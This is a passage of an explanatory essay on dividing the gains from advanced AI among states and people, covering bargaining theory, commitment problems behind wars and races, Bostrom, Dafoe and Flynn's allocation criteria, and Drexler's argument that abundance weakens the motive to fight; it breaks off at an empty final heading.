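# Dividing the benefits of advanced AI acceptably and avoiding a race to control it

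## What makes a division of benefits acceptable

Who should receive the gains from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a question in AI governance, the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI systems. Much of the field's research concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and economic growth that could become several orders of magnitude faster. Gains on that scale could make nearly everyone far richer, but they also give companies and governments a reason to develop superintelligence first and keep the benefits for themselves.

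Superintelligence does not exist as of late 2026, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering. American leaders commonly describe a race with China, as President Donald Trump did with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

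### Parties, wealth and control

A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the outcome affects, which here means almost everyone. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) names firms, governments, publics and researchers as the main political actors. Some of these are key stakeholders, meaning that they can block or wreck an agreement. Examples include a government with nuclear weapons, the company that holds the leading model, and an electorate that can remove the leaders who signed.

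These parties could divide money, access, ownership and control. Money could reach people through taxes, dividends or direct payments. Access means permission to use AI systems. Ownership covers shares in AI companies as well as the chips and data centres that run AI systems. Control is the power to decide what an advanced AI system does, for example through a regulator's veto. It can be divided separately from the other three, so a country could receive a tenth of an AI company's revenue and have no say over its systems.

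The difference between sharing wealth and sharing control matters because whoever controls a sufficiently powerful AI system may be able to change every other term of the deal, including how wealth is divided. If one party keeps all the control, the others can count on the money they were promised only as long as that party remains willing to pay it.

A fight over the division can also destroy part of the benefits. Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* that fighting uses up resources, so there is usually some division of the original total that would have given each side more than it has after the war. With AI, the losses could come from war or from a race in which developers neglect safety.

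### Ten units and two powers

Economists call a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off a Pareto improvement. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. A party's no-agreement outcome is what it expects to get if there is no deal.

An acceptable division must leave every party whose cooperation the deal needs better off than it would be without an agreement. None of these parties must reject the division as unfair or be able to profit later by breaking the deal. The division does not have to be on the frontier.

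Suppose two powers can share 10 units of benefit if they agree. If they don't, they compete, and the first gets 4 units, the second gets 1, and the other 5 are wasted. Any split of all 10 units that gives the first power more than 4 and less than 9 leaves both better off than competing. A split of 6 and 3 would also benefit both, but it lies off the efficient frontier because one of them could have had the remaining unit. Every split that uses all 10 units is on the frontier, so efficiency alone doesn't determine which split to choose. For example, 5 and 5 is efficient, but so is 9.9 and 0.1, which the second power would refuse because it would get more by competing.

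The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out conditions that a solution should meet. No other available outcome should be better for both sides. Two sides in symmetrical positions should gain equally. Removing options that the parties would not have picked should not change what they pick, and neither should the scale on which one measures each side's satisfaction. Only one outcome meets all of these conditions: the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. (Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, later showed that one can replace the condition against waste with a condition of individual rationality, roughly that each side must do better than without a deal, and still get the same answer.)

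If the first power receives x, its gain is x − 4, and the second power's gain is (10 − x) − 1, or 9 − x. The product (x − 4)(9 − x) is largest at x = 6.5, halfway between 4 and 9. So the Nash bargaining solution gives the first power 6.5 units and the second 3.5, and each gains 2.5.

There is also a case for other splits, most obviously equal shares, but also shares in proportion to strength. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this kind of proportional settlement for states that want to avoid a war.

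| Split | First power's gain | Second power's gain | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 4 | Equal shares |
| 6.5 and 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Nash's solution |
| 8 and 2 | 4 | 1 | Shares in proportion to no-agreement outcomes |

All three use every unit and benefit both powers. Mathematics does not settle the choice among them either, because the answer depends on the axioms one starts from. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution, which generally differs from Nash's. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Here that maximum is 5 units for both powers, so the two rules agree.

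Nash wrote of "fair bargains", but his symmetry condition represents equal bargaining skill, not need or desert. His solution favours whoever can do well without a deal. In the example, the first power's share rises by half a unit for each extra unit it could secure without a deal, and by the same amount for each unit it can take away from what the second power would get without one. A power that expects to bargain on these terms has a reason to improve its position beforehand, and with AI that may mean racing. Equal shares would remove this reason, but only while the stronger side still gains from them. The first power would reject an equal split if it could get more than 5 units alone.

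A division can benefit both sides and still be unfair. With a split of 8.9 and 1.1, the second power would lose only a tenth of a unit by refusing, while the first would lose 4.9 units. A government that had to defend such a deal to its own public might well refuse.

### A certain share against a gamble on everything

The example treats every unit of resources as equally valuable. But for most people, and probably for most governments, each additional unit is worth less than the one before, which makes a guaranteed share more attractive than a gamble.

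Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have equal chances of winning a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the leader can impose its preferred outcome and keep doing so. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. They could instead agree on 5,000 each. If each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls (formally, if utility is the logarithm of resources), the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, the square root of 10,000 times 1, while the deal offers fifty times as much. A party with linear values, for which twice the resources are always twice as good, would slightly prefer the gamble, which averages just over 5,000 units, and would sign only to avoid the harm and expense of the contest itself.

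On Forethought's assumptions, both sides prefer an equal split to gambling on victory as long as neither has more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. But the joint gain from a deal shrinks as the odds become more uneven, and it nearly disappears when one side is almost sure to win.

A deal can be good for both sides ex ante, before the uncertainty is resolved, but bad for the winner ex post, once it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that both powers should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but that once superintelligence exists the winner no longer has an incentive to share. They expect the same problem within countries. Virtually everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to seize complete control of the government, but as it becomes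 clearer who stands to gain that kind of power from AI, those people will do more to hold on to it.

### Why rational parties miss deals that would benefit both

Political scientists have studied this kind of failure mostly in the case of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that because war is costly, under broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. He gives three reasons why rational states might still fail to reach it: private information, commitment problems and goods that cannot be divided. Control of the first superintelligence may raise all three problems.

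Private information can hide the range of deals that both sides would accept. In Fearon's example, two states dispute $100, and each can fight for the whole sum at a cost of $20. If both know their chances are even, fighting is worth $30 to each, and any split that gives each at least $31 is better for both. If each is certain it would win, fighting looks worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Talking may not help, because each side has a motive to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or to conceal it to keep a military advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had better intelligence and a sound plan of attack, but explaining the plan to the Russians could have ruined it.

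AI makes a state's strength harder to judge. Delaney observes that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it, and developers may keep their most advanced models to themselves for longer. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate, so two states could go to war, each expecting to win. Openness would probably help, though Delaney warns that learning what a rival has might also make a government more frightened.

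Of the explanations for war that Fearon considers, he finds indivisible goods the least convincing. States can usually pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. He cites Mafia bosses who used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Often the obstacle is people's sense of what they can accept. The dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Two kings could in principle have alternated, but the idea broke so many conventions that it was unworkable in domestic politics. Powell goes further and treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. He argues that even when the parties cannot split the prize, there are agreements they would all prefer to fighting, but they cannot bind themselves to keep them. The loser of a lottery, for instance, could still go to war. Control of a single superintelligent system looks hard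 to split, because the system can obey only one of two governments that give it opposite orders. Vetoes, or limits on what anyone may order, might divide control to some extent, and revenue and access can be divided without this difficulty.

Commitment problems are the most serious of the three for AI. In these, a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one party could gain by breaking it later. Fearon models a rising power and a declining one that contest a prize every year. For example, suppose the prize is worth 1 unit a year and each year counts for 0.9 of the year before, so the whole stream is worth 10 units today. Each side has an even chance of winning a war this year, but from next year the rising power would win with probability 0.8. War would reduce the declining power's payoff by 1 unit. If the declining power fights now, it expects 5 − 1 = 4 units. If it waits, the rising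 power can offer it at most this year's whole prize, and from next year will use its new strength to take 0.9 of each prize. The 0.1 left to the declining power each year is worth 0.9 units today, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 units. Both sides would prefer a permanent equal split, worth 5 units to each, to war. But the rising power cannot commit to keeping that split, so the declining power attacks.

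In general, the declining power fights when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising power's chances of victory now and later, c is the declining power's cost of war, and δ is the weight of next year relative to this one. Neither power in the model is mistaken or greedy. The declining power fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than an invasion.

The same problem arises when parties negotiate over a source of power. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, in large part because Finnish leaders feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Conceding control over advanced AI could carry the same risk on a much larger scale. Conceding money is safer, at least while the recipient cannot quickly use it to gain a lead in AI.

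The severity of the commitment problem depends on how much power the first superintelligence would give its developer. Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which no outside body could hold it to its promises. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give two reasons why a promise made beforehand would be hard to believe. The gains from exploiting such an advantage could far exceed any penalty for breaking the promise. Intentions can also change, because officials leave office or because power tempts them.

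There are good reasons to doubt that the shift would be so complete. Patell and Guest themselves say it is unclear whether a decisive advantage is possible, since the leader would have to reduce the damage from retaliation to a level it could tolerate. Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that advanced AI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, the losing side keeps some power to punish a broken promise, which makes a lasting division much easier to reach. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that leaders would start a preventive war against a nuclear-armed rival over a danger that many leaders regard as science fiction. But they do not rule it out, citing the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war.

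Belief in a decisive advantage can do damage even if it is false, because governments act on what they expect. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race for superintelligence also imply a higher risk of great-power war. A rival that shares those assumptions has a reason to stop the leader by force.

Uncertainty can also lower the standard that a promise of restraint has to meet. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Patell and Guest argue that the promise then need not be certain, as long as it reduces the rival's fear enough that war no longer looks worthwhile and holds until the balance of power changes again. A rising power can also give up part of its new strength. In Fearon's reading, states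 did this through the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains, weakening their motive to attack. On Forethought's account, the equivalent for AI would be for two powers to grow in proportion and retaliate against small breaches. That could work only while each can observe what the other has and no single breach is large enough to decide the contest.

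## Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's criteria for dividing the gains

Most of the people whom superintelligence would affect can't bargain for a share of the benefits, because they can neither walk away nor do damage. Their claim to a share has to rest on something else. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom and colleagues look for reasons to share that people with very different politics could accept. They derive three criteria: everyone should receive some of the benefit, a wide range of modest claims should be met once doing so takes few resources, and wealth and power should not shift more than necessary.

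### A change of direction instead of a theory of justice

The usual way to decide who should get what is to defend one standard and apply it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), for example, proposes that an AI system maximise the average of f(u) over all humans, where u measures how far an outcome satisfies a person's values and f gives more weight to gains for the least satisfied. This formula gives a definite answer, but only for people who already accept f and agree on whom to include in the average. If a system's owners include only themselves, the formula serves only them.

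Bostrom and colleagues ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change the weight people put on a goal, whatever weight they started with, which lets them avoid choosing a standard. In their notation, someone who now gives economic equality an emphasis of X should give it an emphasis of f<sub>Y</sub>(X) in circumstances Y. If one person rates the importance of equality at 2 out of 10, another rates it at 7, and the circumstances are a reason to add 1, they move to 3 and 8. They still disagree, but both now want more equality than before. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach because it attaches a direction of movement to every starting point, like the arrows on a wind map.

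The approach is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence pushed each ideology in a different direction, f would only be a lookup table. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also leave out any advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, if superintelligence gave two countries more reason to attack each other, "attack more" would not count as a criterion, even though it would be a pattern of sorts.

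A commentator on the web forum LessWrong, in *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, praised the reasoning as simple and sensible but could not tell how much of what matters the list covers. Bostrom and colleagues say themselves that it may be incomplete. Someone else in the discussion raised a deeper problem, that the method works only if facts matter to people in a shared way. Very cheap goods may greatly change the priorities of someone who thinks mostly about material consumption, but hardly affect those of someone who thinks mostly about dignity and relationships.

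The criteria support greater generosity but don't specify a division, which limits their use in negotiations. Two governments could each become more generous for the reasons given in the paper and still find no division that both would accept.

### Payment for a risk that nobody agreed to

The first circumstance is that developing superintelligence may put everyone's life at risk. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the danger without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. The first criterion, universal benefit, is therefore that everyone who is alive at the transition or could be harmed by it should get some share of the benefits.

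They generalise the point as a Risk Compensation Principle. The law can normally make people pay for damage after they cause it, but this fails when the victim would be dead or the person responsible could not afford the bill. Both would be true of human extinction. They therefore propose that policymakers consider compensating people for the risk itself, whether or not the harm occurs. They also warn against applying the principle too eagerly, because inventors benefit strangers who never pay them. Charging inventors for the risks they create while ignoring these benefits could discourage useful work.

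The girl is not a key stakeholder, so under Nash's solution she would get a share only if someone who can block a deal insisted on it. The universal benefit criterion gives her a claim anyway, but Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe its size only as a "reasonable degree" of compensation.

Compensation is also different from consent. Some people would refuse a one in ten chance of death at any price, and a payment does not give them the right to refuse. *Absolutist AI* (2023) makes the related argument that societies do not let elected officials simply maximise expected value, and that similar limits should plausibly apply to people who build technology that will affect all of humanity. On this view, a developer that promised everyone a generous payment would still need some kind of permission.

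### Reshuffling, and whom continuity protects

The second circumstance is that superintelligence could reshuffle wealth and power to an unusual degree. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two effects. Concentration makes income or influence more unequal, and in the extreme case one person owns and controls everything. Permutation makes people's future positions depend less on their present ones, as when today's rich become poor and others take their place.

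They describe several ways this could happen without claiming that it will:

- Wages are more evenly spread than income from capital. Machines that replace workers would move income from wages to the owners of capital.
- The first developer of superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage and determine the whole future.
- Rapid change could ruin established firms and make fortunes for people who happened to bet correctly.
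- With automated police and surveillance, a regime could stay in power without support from the public or even from other elites, and so keep more of the national output for itself.

Diversifying protects investors only partly. Many start-ups and private companies do not sell shares to the public, an asset may have made most of its gains before anyone notices it, and a gambler who wins a big enough bet can end up richer than even a perfectly diversified investor.

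From this they derive the criterion of continuity. The path to superintelligence should keep enough order for people to make agreements, including social safety nets, and rely on them, and it should not make concentration or permutation larger than necessary. The LessWrong commentator summarised this as a wish for policies that do more to sustain the existing distribution of wealth and power. That is somewhat stronger than what they wrote, since they call only for a "reasonable degree" of continuity and combine it with a guaranteed benefit for everyone. But the criterion still favours people who already have a lot to lose.

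In a footnote, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn distinguish two kinds of permutation. One is like an ordinary lottery, in which people with more tickets can expect to win more. In the other, everyone's name goes into an urn and each person takes over the position of whoever they draw, which would benefit the poor on average at the expense of today's elites. They reply that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, not for a few of the poor to swap places with the rich.

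A small example shows the limits of the reply. Suppose nine people have 1 unit of wealth each and a tenth person has 91. A draw from the urn would still leave nine people with 1 unit and one with 91, so an egalitarian would gain nothing. But the draw would give each poor person a one in ten chance of 91 units and no chance of ending up with less than 1, so a self-interested poor person should want it, leaving aside the disorder it would cause. Continuity is thus easiest to justify to those who are comfortable now. The criterion may make a deal easier to reach, though not fairer, because those who are comfortable include most of the governments and companies that could block one.

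### Not knowing who will win

The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people are actually behind such a veil with advanced AI, because nobody knows for certain who will build it, when or where. Most people prefer a guaranteed share of wealth to a gamble on it, so they should want a kind of insurance in which the winners hand over part of their gains.

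Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn extend the argument from wealth to power. They suggest that most people would rather be sure of having power over their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of power over none. Both options give power over one life on average, so someone who prefers the certain option must value power over the first life more than power over each of the other nine. If ten people took this gamble together and exactly one could win, the other nine would have no power even over their own lives.

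This gives individuals a reason to want control spread widely, at least enough that each person keeps guaranteed rights and a decent amount of control over their immediate circumstances. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn note that international human rights agreements already support this. But China has not ratified one of the two main covenants, on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the other, on economic, social and cultural rights.

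Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn offer no survey of what most people would choose, though the preference seems very plausible for ordinary citizens. It is less plausible for the leader of a powerful country or company, who might expect to live comfortably and freely even after losing an AI race, and would then be gambling mainly for power over others. The argument also supports personal freedom more strongly than it supports a say in what AI systems do. In practice the two may be hard to separate, because whoever controls a sufficiently powerful system could take away everyone else's rights.

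If the world were heading for a catastrophe that only drastic measures could prevent, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn would also want some actor or actors to be able to take those measures. They say this could involve preferring a path that gives someone a decisive strategic advantage. But an actor strong enough to stabilise the world would also be strong enough to ignore the insurance scheme.

The veil of ignorance about who will win has probably become thinner since 2018. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) says the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in October 2026 that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI-related equipment. The number of countries that produce 95 per cent of global growth had fallen from 54 in April to 32. These figures are indirect evidence at best, and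 the IMF attributes the shift in growth partly to a war that disrupted energy supplies. Still, people in most countries very likely see little chance of their own government winning. They would gain most from the insurance but have little to offer in return.

### The price of $40,000 for everyone

The fourth circumstance is "cornucopia", Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's term for abundance so extreme that a small fraction of output would be enough to achieve many goals almost completely. Their main example is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone in the world, along with futuristic health care and other goods, costing 5 per cent of world output. Such abundance could also give rivals less reason to fight over the total.

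Paying the income alone to 7.6 billion people would cost $304 trillion a year. For that to be 5 per cent of output, the world economy would have to produce about $6,000 trillion a year. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates and $128 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices in poorer countries. So the economy would need to grow to roughly 50 to 75 times its 2017 size.

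More recent figures change the result. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of 8.3 billion people for July 2026. World output in 2026 will be about $128 trillion at market exchange rates, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), and about $223 trillion at purchasing power parity, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

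| | 2017 output, 7.6 billion people | 2026 output, 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of $40,000 each | $304 trillion | $332 trillion |
| Output at which this is 5 per cent | $6.1 quadrillion | $6.6 quadrillion |
| Growth needed, market exchange rates | 75 times | 52 times |
| Growth needed, purchasing power parity | 48 times | 30 times |

Much of the apparent progress is due to inflation, since $40,000 buys less than it did in 2017. Going by the growth rates in the IMF's table, real output rose by 26 to 31 per cent between 2017 and 2026, while the population grew by about 9 per cent. The economy would still have to grow by a factor of about 40 to 65 to provide an income with the same purchasing power as $40,000 had in 2017.

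At the growth rates the IMF expects for 2026, that would take between 120 and 160 years, even if the population stayed constant. Bostrom and colleagues have much faster growth in mind. They note that six doublings would be enough, and cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that the economy could double every year or even every month after machines reach human-level intelligence. The income would then become affordable in about six years or six months. Without such growth the plan fails, because five per cent of output in 2026 would provide each person with only about $770 a year, and even an equal division of all output only about $15,400.

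If the growth did arrive, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think the case for a guaranteed income would be much stronger than it is now. Today a guaranteed income would pay less, redistribute a larger share of output, and might lead people to work less. People working less would hardly matter in an economy where machines do nearly all the work.

### Why a little generosity could matter so much

The third criterion is epsilon-magnanimity, named after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It applies to goals that need limited resources and that few people oppose except because of the resources they use. It requires that these goals be met once they take only a minute fraction of the total. They include basic welfare, artistic projects, community goods and help for animals.

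Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagine a state so rich that 0.1 per cent of its output would give everyone in the world an excellent life. Whether the state gave 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent might then make little difference, but whether it gave 0.1 per cent or nothing might make an enormous one. Becoming that rich would take much more growth than funding the guaranteed income. For the United States to provide $40,000 a year for everyone in the world from 0.1 per cent of its output, its economy would have to be about ten thousand times its present size.

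Whether the first step matters more than the second depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose people elsewhere live on $1,000 a year, and 0.1 per cent would add $40,000 for each of them. Then 10 per cent would add $4 million. The first step multiplies their income by 41, and the second, from 0.1 to 10 per cent, multiplies it by a further 98. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the second step is worth slightly more to them, although it costs 99 times as much. If returns diminish faster, for example if well-being is measured by −1/income, the first step is worth about 40 times as much as the second. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's claim is therefore right for needs that a person can nearly satisfy, such as food, shelter and medicine, and less certain for everything else that money can buy.

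Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in conditions of extreme abundance, it matters most to minimise the probability that the rich state gives nothing. If the state has a 10 per cent chance of giving 10 per cent and otherwise gives nothing, its average generosity is ten times higher than if it were certain to give 0.1 per cent, but nine times out of ten the rest of the world stays poor.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn see two ways to do this. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence, or a single very powerful actor could be generous. The second depends entirely on that actor's character. When resources are abundant, acting on a small impulse uses little of them, whether the impulse is kind or cruel, and someone with complete control could have both kinds. Having many influential actors seems safer, partly because people who dislike how one of them behaves might be able to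 turn to another.

The floor also needs a means of enforcement. Companies could pledge in advance to give away extreme profits, and governments could write guarantees into law. But a participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that law and money are likely to become increasingly irrelevant, and that governments will probably matter after superintelligence only if its developers programmed it to care about them. If that is right, legal guarantees would offer little protection, and the floor would have to be one of the AI system's goals.

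The floor might also seem unfair. When 5 per cent of output pays for the guaranteed income, average output is $800,000 per person. People who live only on the guarantee have a twentieth of that, which in relative terms is like living on $770 a year in 2026. They would be far better off than most people are today, but they could still feel cheated. More money for everyone would not settle disputes over status or political influence, because one person can rise in rank only if someone else falls. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn accept that providing more than the minimum would be better and that their other criteria support it. They also expect some kinds of inequality to matter less in a world of superintelligence and others to matter more.

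Even if people agreed to a small share, their consent might not be valid. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn consider a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that valid consent might then require each person to have a qualified AI adviser of their own.

The LessWrong commentator thought the points on allocation would apply to any technological revolution, including the industrial one. That seems true of reshuffling, and to some extent of abundance. But the industrial revolution did not threaten to kill everyone, so the case for universal benefit depends more on features specific to superintelligence.

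### Claims from digital minds

Some future AI systems may also have a claim to the gains. Bostrom and colleagues think such systems may have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. They address this separately from allocation, under criteria that call for preventing the mistreatment of digital minds and controlling how many of them people create.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, raise the possibility of minds with "superhumanly strong claims" to resources and influence. *Absolutist AI* gives an example in which the resources that make a hundred humans happy could instead make a million digital beings ten times happier, so each unit of resources would produce 100,000 times as much happiness if it went to the digital beings. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, argues that every existing theory that ranks outcomes by well-being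 alone would recommend giving everything to such AI systems, at least if the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Hong develops an alternative on which AI should not replace humanity.

Epsilon-magnanimity offers a partial compromise. Once the economy is large enough, 95 per cent of output could go to digital minds and the remaining 5 per cent would still pay every human $40,000 a year. But the guarantee fails if it also covers minds that anyone can copy. If there were ten digital minds for every human and all received equal payments, the same 5 per cent would provide only about $3,600 each. One suggested remedy is to require anyone who creates a new mind to set aside enough money for it to live well.

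Votes raise the same problem. If digital minds could vote, whoever made the most copies could win elections. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, limit the creation of new voters, or let political power go to those who can pay for copies. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe a version of the first option in which voting rights are inherited. A person who creates a new mind would split their vote with it, as would a parent with a child, so no family could gain influence by multiplying.

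## Drexler's argument that a far larger total weakens the motive to fight

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn mention only briefly that abundance could give rivals less reason to fight. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, bases a case for cooperation between great powers on this idea. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at a conference in London, Drexler (2018) asked how competition for resources would change if AI multiplied them a thousandfold. He developed his answer in an essay of the same title (Drexler, 2024). By "Paretotopian" he means futures in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost nobody is worse off.

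Drexler argues that a party expecting the total to grow far larger has little to gain by taking 90 per cent of it instead of half, and much to lose if the attempt starts a war. He is right about the arithmetic if the war would destroy that growth. But greater wealth does less to satisfy people who want status or power, and it does not stop a weaker country from fearing a stronger one. To address that fear, Drexler relies on a separate claim about defence, which has much less support.

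### From fixed resources to a thousandfold expansion

Drexler begins with two parties, A and B, who divide a fixed quantity of resources. Whatever A gains, B loses, so their interests are directly opposed.

He then considers a total that grows by 50 per cent. If A and B each start with 0.5 units, an equal split of the new total, 1.5, gives each 0.75, so both can gain. But if A takes 90 per cent, B is left with 0.15, less than a third of what it had. Growth on this scale allows a deal that benefits both, but A still has a strong reason to seize the larger share, and B has a strong reason to resist.

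In the last step the total grows to 1,000. If A takes 90 per cent, B still receives 100 units, which is 200 times its original holding. The total needs to grow only fivefold for a tenth of it to equal what B started with. At the 3.5 per cent a year that Drexler gives as typical for the world economy, 50 per cent growth takes about 12 years and thousandfold growth takes about 200, far longer than any government plans ahead. He thinks AI could bring thousandfold growth within the period that decision-makers consider.

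Drexler compares the shares using logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of resources adds the same utility. A party that goes from 0.5 units to x units gains ln(x/0.5).

| Total grows to | A's gain from half | A's gain from 90 per cent | B's gain if A takes 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

When the total grows to 1.5, an equal split gives A only 41 per cent of the utility it could gain by grabbing, compared with 92 per cent when the total grows to 1,000.

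Drexler said in the talk that "greed brings risk", because the other side is likely to resist. Suppose that trying to take 90 per cent leads with probability p to a conflict that wipes out all the growth and returns A to 0.5 units. The attempt is then worth (1 − p) times the gain from a 90 per cent share. It stops being worthwhile when p exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the two gains, which is about 59 per cent for the smaller expansion and 8 per cent for the larger. For the thousandfold expansion, A would have to be more than 92 per cent sure of success, and few plans to seize nine-tenths of the world's resources could be that certain to work.

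### What the arithmetic depends on

Drexler writes that the difference in perceived value between 50 and 90 per cent becomes relatively small. On a logarithmic scale, the absolute difference stays at ln 1.8, or 0.59, because 90 per cent of any total is 1.8 times as much as half of it. But the amount A puts at risk by grabbing grows from 0.41 to 6.91.

The argument therefore holds only if A misses out on the expansion when its grab for control fails. If A still gets 10 per cent of the enlarged total after losing, the break-even risk is ln 1.8 divided by ln 9, or about 27 per cent, however large the total becomes, so a larger total does nothing to deter A from fighting.

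A far larger total also adds less to the case against fighting when war would be catastrophic anyway. If a failed grab left A with a hundredth of its original holding, the break-even risk would be 10.5 per cent for the small expansion and 4.9 per cent for the large one, so fear of the war itself would be A's main reason not to fight.

In a footnote, Drexler gives a different reason why the larger share might not tempt A. Logarithmic utility treats a rise in yearly income from $100,000 to $200,000 as equal to a rise from $100 million to $200 million. Drexler observes that most people earning $100,000 would be far more motivated by the first rise, because either $100 million or $200 million would transform their lives. How much a future gain seems to matter depends on a person's circumstances when they choose. To someone choosing today, 500 units and 900 units both look like enormous wealth.

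One way to represent this is to let returns diminish faster, for example by measuring utility as −1/resources. The difference in utility between the two shares then almost vanishes as the total grows. For a party with linear values, the difference grows in proportion to the total.

| How A values resources | Break-even risk, total of 1.5 | Break-even risk, total of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 71 per cent | 44 per cent |
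| Logarithm | 59 per cent | 8 per cent |
| −1/resources | 47 per cent | 0.04 per cent |

Further growth in the total would not make the linear party cautious, since its break-even risk never falls below 44 per cent. Others might still be able to trade with it if it wants different things from them.

Drexler adds in a footnote that decision-makers must in effect face a single choice about the whole expansion. Growth of 50 per cent repeated 17 times also comes to about a thousandfold. If A could try a grab at every step, and lost only that step's growth if it failed, the break-even risk at each step would be 59 per cent. This seriously limits the argument, because even very fast growth would probably offer many chances to grab. The parties would need an agreement covering the whole expansion, and would have to trust each other to keep it throughout.

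### Status and power over others

In the talk, Drexler imagined a future without poverty in which everyone keeps their place in the wealth ranking. Billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who want to keep their position, but it doesn't help those who want a higher one.

Positional goods are goods that people value because others have less of them. Suppose A gives equal weight to the logarithm of its own resources and the logarithm of the ratio of its resources to B's. Its break-even risk for the thousandfold expansion then rises from 8 to 29 per cent. If A cared only about the ratio, an equal split would be worth nothing to it, and it would accept any risk short of certain failure.

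Drexler thinks vast wealth can ease rivalry over status to some degree. He says it also helps that people can have enough of some things and that information can benefit one person without leaving less for another. But he concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025), a later essay, shows how much this matters with a simple set of payoffs. Two great powers each get 95 points if both cooperate. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. A state would therefore need a more than 97.5 per cent chance of winning to prefer a contest to cooperation. Drexler concedes in a footnote that the small gap between 95 and 100 reflects only material welfare, and may undervalue the joy of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred national soil. If victory were worth 200 points, the state would need only a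 more than 65 per cent chance.

Drexler suggested in 2018 that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd to people who expected great abundance. That is probably right about fish and gas, but governments also regard territory as a matter of sovereignty and national pride, which greater wealth would not make less scarce. Many real disputes involve such motives. Rendall and colleagues allow that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, though they also cite a contrary paper, Jens Jørund Tyssedal's *The Mirage of Abundance*.

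### Fear of a stronger neighbour

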